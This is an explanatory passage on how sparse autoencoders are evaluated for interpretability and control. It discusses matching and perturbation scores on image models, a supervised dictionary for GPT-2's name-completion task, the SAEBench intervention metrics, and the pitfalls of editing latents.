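Before comparing SAEs, Klotz and colleagues ran their scores and three established metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations.

| Metric | What it measures | Result without training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | F1 against human labels | Clearly lower |
| Perturbation score | Response to edits | Close to zero |
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | Similarity of the images on which a latent fires | Little change |
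| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | How well latents predict labelled attributes | Little change for birds, lower for scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours | Higher for the untrained SAE, lower for random activations |

CKNNA's result makes sense because an untrained SAE applies random weights to each activation vector, and random weights tend to keep similar vectors similar. CKNNA measures whether that similarity is preserved, which has little to do with whether any latent has a meaning. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the two monosemanticity scores, because the scores were designed for single latents and the researchers averaged them over the whole dictionary.

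The matching score was lower without training, but an untrained SAE's score still rose steadily with dictionary size, so the researchers subtract the untrained score when they compare sizes. The perturbation score is partly protected against chance matches, because if a latent matches "striped breast" by chance, adding stripes should switch it off about as often as on.

### Why larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

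The main results for CLIP are in figures without exact values, but the directions are clear.

| SAE | Birds, matching | Birds, response to edits | Scenes, response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 latents | Follows matching | Declines in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows matching | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Declines in the largest dictionaries |
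| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable for groups | Declines only at 4,096 |

For scenes, matching improved with size for all four SAE types, then levelled off. Groups of latents always matched better than single latents, but every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors.

For birds, TopK matching improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits got much worse. Klotz and colleagues conclude that larger TopK dictionaries can fit the labels without representing the concepts, but they don't test why. One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has room for more latents that detect species. As in the earlier example of yellow-bellied birds, a few of these latents can together match "yellow belly" well. But they wouldn't respond to an edit to a bird's belly, because the edit wouldn't change its species.

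This would apply to every type of SAE, so it doesn't explain why TopK did worst, but competition between latents might. A TopK SAE always keeps the 32 strongest latents, so an edit can switch off a latent by strengthening others, even if the latent's own input hasn't changed. JumpReLU latents don't compete this way, and their response was more stable. However, BatchTopK also declined on scenes, even though its latents compete only across a whole batch. It would help to run images through the generator without requesting any change. If the matched latents still switched on or off, the large dictionaries would be reacting to the generator's style.

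The results also depend on the network. With DINOv2, the decline for TopK was shallower for groups of latents, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. This weakens the paper's general advice to use moderate dictionary sizes.

Across the 24 combinations of SAE type and size, matching and perturbation scores were positively correlated for birds. For scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Much of the correlation for birds comes from the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, whose scores on both measures rose and fell together across sizes. These dictionaries also reconstructed new bird images less well as they grew, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Some of the correlation may therefore arise only because overfitted dictionaries do badly on both measures.

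On scenes, as dictionary size increased, matching kept improving or levelled off after the response to edits had begun to fall. With this pattern, the correlation between the two scores can be low even when they are strongly related. If matching scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and perturbation scores were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation would be zero, although both scores rise over the first three dictionary sizes. The scores may diverge because of context. Removing a ball leaves the court, the players and the rackets, and a larger dictionary could match "sports ball" better by using latents for these things, which the edit doesn't affect.

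Even the positive correlation for birds is across whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the concepts with the best matches within one dictionary are also the ones whose latents respond.

### A supervised dictionary as the standard

Researchers test control by changing the latents, so they need a standard for what a successful change looks like. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) get this standard in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a second, labeled dictionary and running the same tests on it as on the SAEs.

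They used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) had already traced how the network does this. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name. Others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Three attributes describe each sentence well: the recipient (Mary), the giver (John) and which of them comes first.

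The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "recipient is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences with Mary as the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. This resembles the difference-in-means method in AxBench. An activation vector a is then approximately

a ≈ average + v(recipient) + v(giver) + v(order)

To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, researchers subtract one vector and add another:

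new a = a − v(recipient is Mary) + v(recipient is Alice)

For example, if the vector for Mary is (1, 0) and the vector for Alice is (0, 2), the activation vector (3, 5) becomes (2, 7). The parts for the giver and the order do not change.

Makelov and colleagues computed these vectors from 20,000 sentences for groups of heads with the same function. They first checked that the supervised dictionary did well on their tests, then used it to judge SAEs on approximation, control and interpretability.

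**Approximation.** The network's performance is the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong names, which averages about 3.3. The first test, a version of loss recovered, measures the fraction of this difference that remains when reconstructions replace the activations. If the difference were 3.0, the score would be 3.0/3.3, or 0.91. The second test removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error. Performance should then fall about as far as it does with the average activation alone. If it falls less, the error still contains information the network can use.

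Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but those trained on ordinary web text did not.

**Control.** To change one attribute of a sentence, the researchers compared its activation vector with the vector for a sentence that had the new value. They removed some latents active in the first vector and added some active in the second, choosing those that brought the first vector closest to the second. They counted an edit as accurate if the network produced the same next token as when they inserted the second vector itself.

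The accuracy of an edit doesn't show whether it changed only the intended concept. If an SAE had one latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order, swapping a single latent would change the recipient perfectly, but only by replacing the whole description of the sentence. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, compared with the supervised edit.

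When an edit could remove one latent and add one, standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. SAEs with frozen random directions, used as a control, did significantly worse. But all these SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task, and for TopK the researchers set the number of active latents to three, the number of known attributes. These conditions make control much easier than it is with a general-purpose SAE. With standard SAEs trained on web text, even changing 32 latents sometimes failed.

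Two smaller experiments fit this pattern. In a task about comparing years, the researchers again trained the SAEs on the task. Swapping two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. In a task about children's favourite animals and sports, they used TopK SAEs trained on the network's full training data, and changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

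Many latents had an F1 above 0.8 for an attribute value or a simple combination, such as "the giver is John and comes first". Makelov and colleagues tested whether these labels were useful for control by choosing the latents to edit by their F1 instead of by the best fit. With SAEs trained on the task, this worked not much worse, so the latents that matched an attribute helped to control it.

The tests also showed that the SAEs mostly missed one concept the network uses, the name of the giver. In one head, removing the giver's name changes the network's performance about as much as removing the recipient's. Yet the SAEs found a latent for nearly every recipient and for at most 22 of the givers, even after a wide search over training settings. The vectors for recipients are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the givers. An SAE can therefore lack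 a latent for a concept that is important to the network's performance because another concept contributes more to the reconstruction error.

### Intervention metrics in SAEBench

A supervised dictionary requires detailed knowledge of one task, which makes it hard to build for many concepts. SAEBench includes four intervention metrics that need less preparation.

| Metric | Change to the latents | A good result |
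|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Copy some strengths from one entity to another | The model changes its answer about one attribute only |
| Unlearning | Force latents for biology to negative values | The model fails questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Set a few latents to zero | A biased probe gets better at its intended task |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set one class's latents to zero | Only the probe for that class gets worse |

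RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. To make the model place Paris in Japan, researchers run the model on "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copy the strengths of selected latents from the Tokyo run to the Paris run. The model should then answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

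If the country changed in 80% of cases and the other attributes survived in 90%, the score would be 0.85. Copying nothing or copying everything would score about 0.5, because the first would leave the country unchanged and the second would change the other attributes too. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions, so the useful part of the scale runs only from roughly 0.5 to 0.87.

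For the RAVEL score, a mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples selects the latents that give the best combined result, rather than the single latent that best matches "country". A good score therefore shows that some set of latents separates the attributes, but a matching rule might not choose that set.

For SCR, suppose a probe learns to tell professors from nurses in biographies where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It will rely partly on gender. If researchers can find the latents for gender and set them to zero, the probe should be more accurate on biographies of female professors and male nurses. For TPP, setting the latents for "nurse" to zero should make the probe for nurses less accurate without affecting the probes for other professions.

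SCR and TPP both set latents to zero because this removes a concept only if the researchers have found all the latents that carry it. Forcing up one latent, by contrast, can be enough to change what a model writes even if the concept is spread over many. But SCR and TPP measure only how probes classify the SAE's output, without running the rest of the network, so unlike RAVEL and the unlearning test, they can't show that a latent controls behaviour.

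At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Most other SAE types got worse at SCR as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed, so it probably wasn't just because 20 latents are a smaller part of a larger dictionary. They suspect feature splitting. Like the image edits, this decline suggests that larger dictionaries can isolate concepts less well. However, Matryoshka SAEs, which did best here, responded relatively weakly to the edited scenes.

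The results also depend on sparsity and on the network. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0 values above 400, which is far more active latents than most researchers would want to read. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The unlearning test is the narrowest of the four because Gemma 2 2B scored well enough on only one of the available question sets to make testing worthwhile.

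### How interventions on latents can mislead

An edit to the latents rarely produces the activation vector that a real change in the input would have produced. One source of error is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers often save this remainder and add it back after editing the latents, so that nothing outside the dictionary changes. But if the remainder for Paris still contains some information about France, adding it back works against the edit. In RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02, so they left it out. Leaving it out also discards everything else in the remainder. Forcing latents to negative values, as in the unlearning test, takes the vector further from normal, because an SAE's strengths are never negative in normal use. The model may fail the questions because the vector has become abnormal,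 so the test also checks other subjects.

Researchers can detect only the side effects they measure. RAVEL's attributes for cities are country, continent and language. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, and the model then also places it in Asia, the edit would count as poorly isolated, even though a model that reasons consistently should make that change. The edit could also change the population the model gives for Paris without affecting the score.

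Networks can also compensate for an intervention. GPT-2 small has backup heads that can copy the name when the main ones fail. If researchers removed a name from one head and the answer stayed the same, they might wrongly conclude that the head's latents don't matter. Makelov and colleagues reduce this risk by editing groups of heads at once, including the backups. Tamkin and colleagues faced a similar problem because several layers stored their automaton's state. An edit that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that has the intended effect.

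The supervised standard can be wrong too. Makelov and colleagues chose attributes that earlier work had found in the network, and also tested alternatives. Describing each sentence by its first, second and third names seems just as natural but approximated the network's behaviour poorly. Combining each name with its position worked about as well as their own choice and gave nearly the same reconstructions. Their tests can therefore rule out a bad description but can't always distinguish between two good ones.

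An SAE might also spread the information about a name across latents that each fire for a group of names. Suppose one latent fires for Mary and Anna, another for Mary and Kate, and all three names are equally common. Only Mary activates both, so together they identify her, but each has an F1 of only 0.67 for her. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs learned something closer to these overlapping groups than to one latent per name. They therefore judge edits mainly by their effects, without requiring the latents to match the supervised vectors. Such an SAE could control the recipient quite well and still do badly on one-to-one matching.

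Averaging works in Makelov and colleagues' task because they chose the recipient, giver and order independently. In text not built from such templates, attributes tend to be correlated. If most nurses in a collection of biographies are women, the average vector for "nurse" will also contain some of the direction for "woman", and using it to edit profession could also change gender. When attributes are correlated, they recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by regression, which can separate profession from gender only if the collection includes some male nurses.
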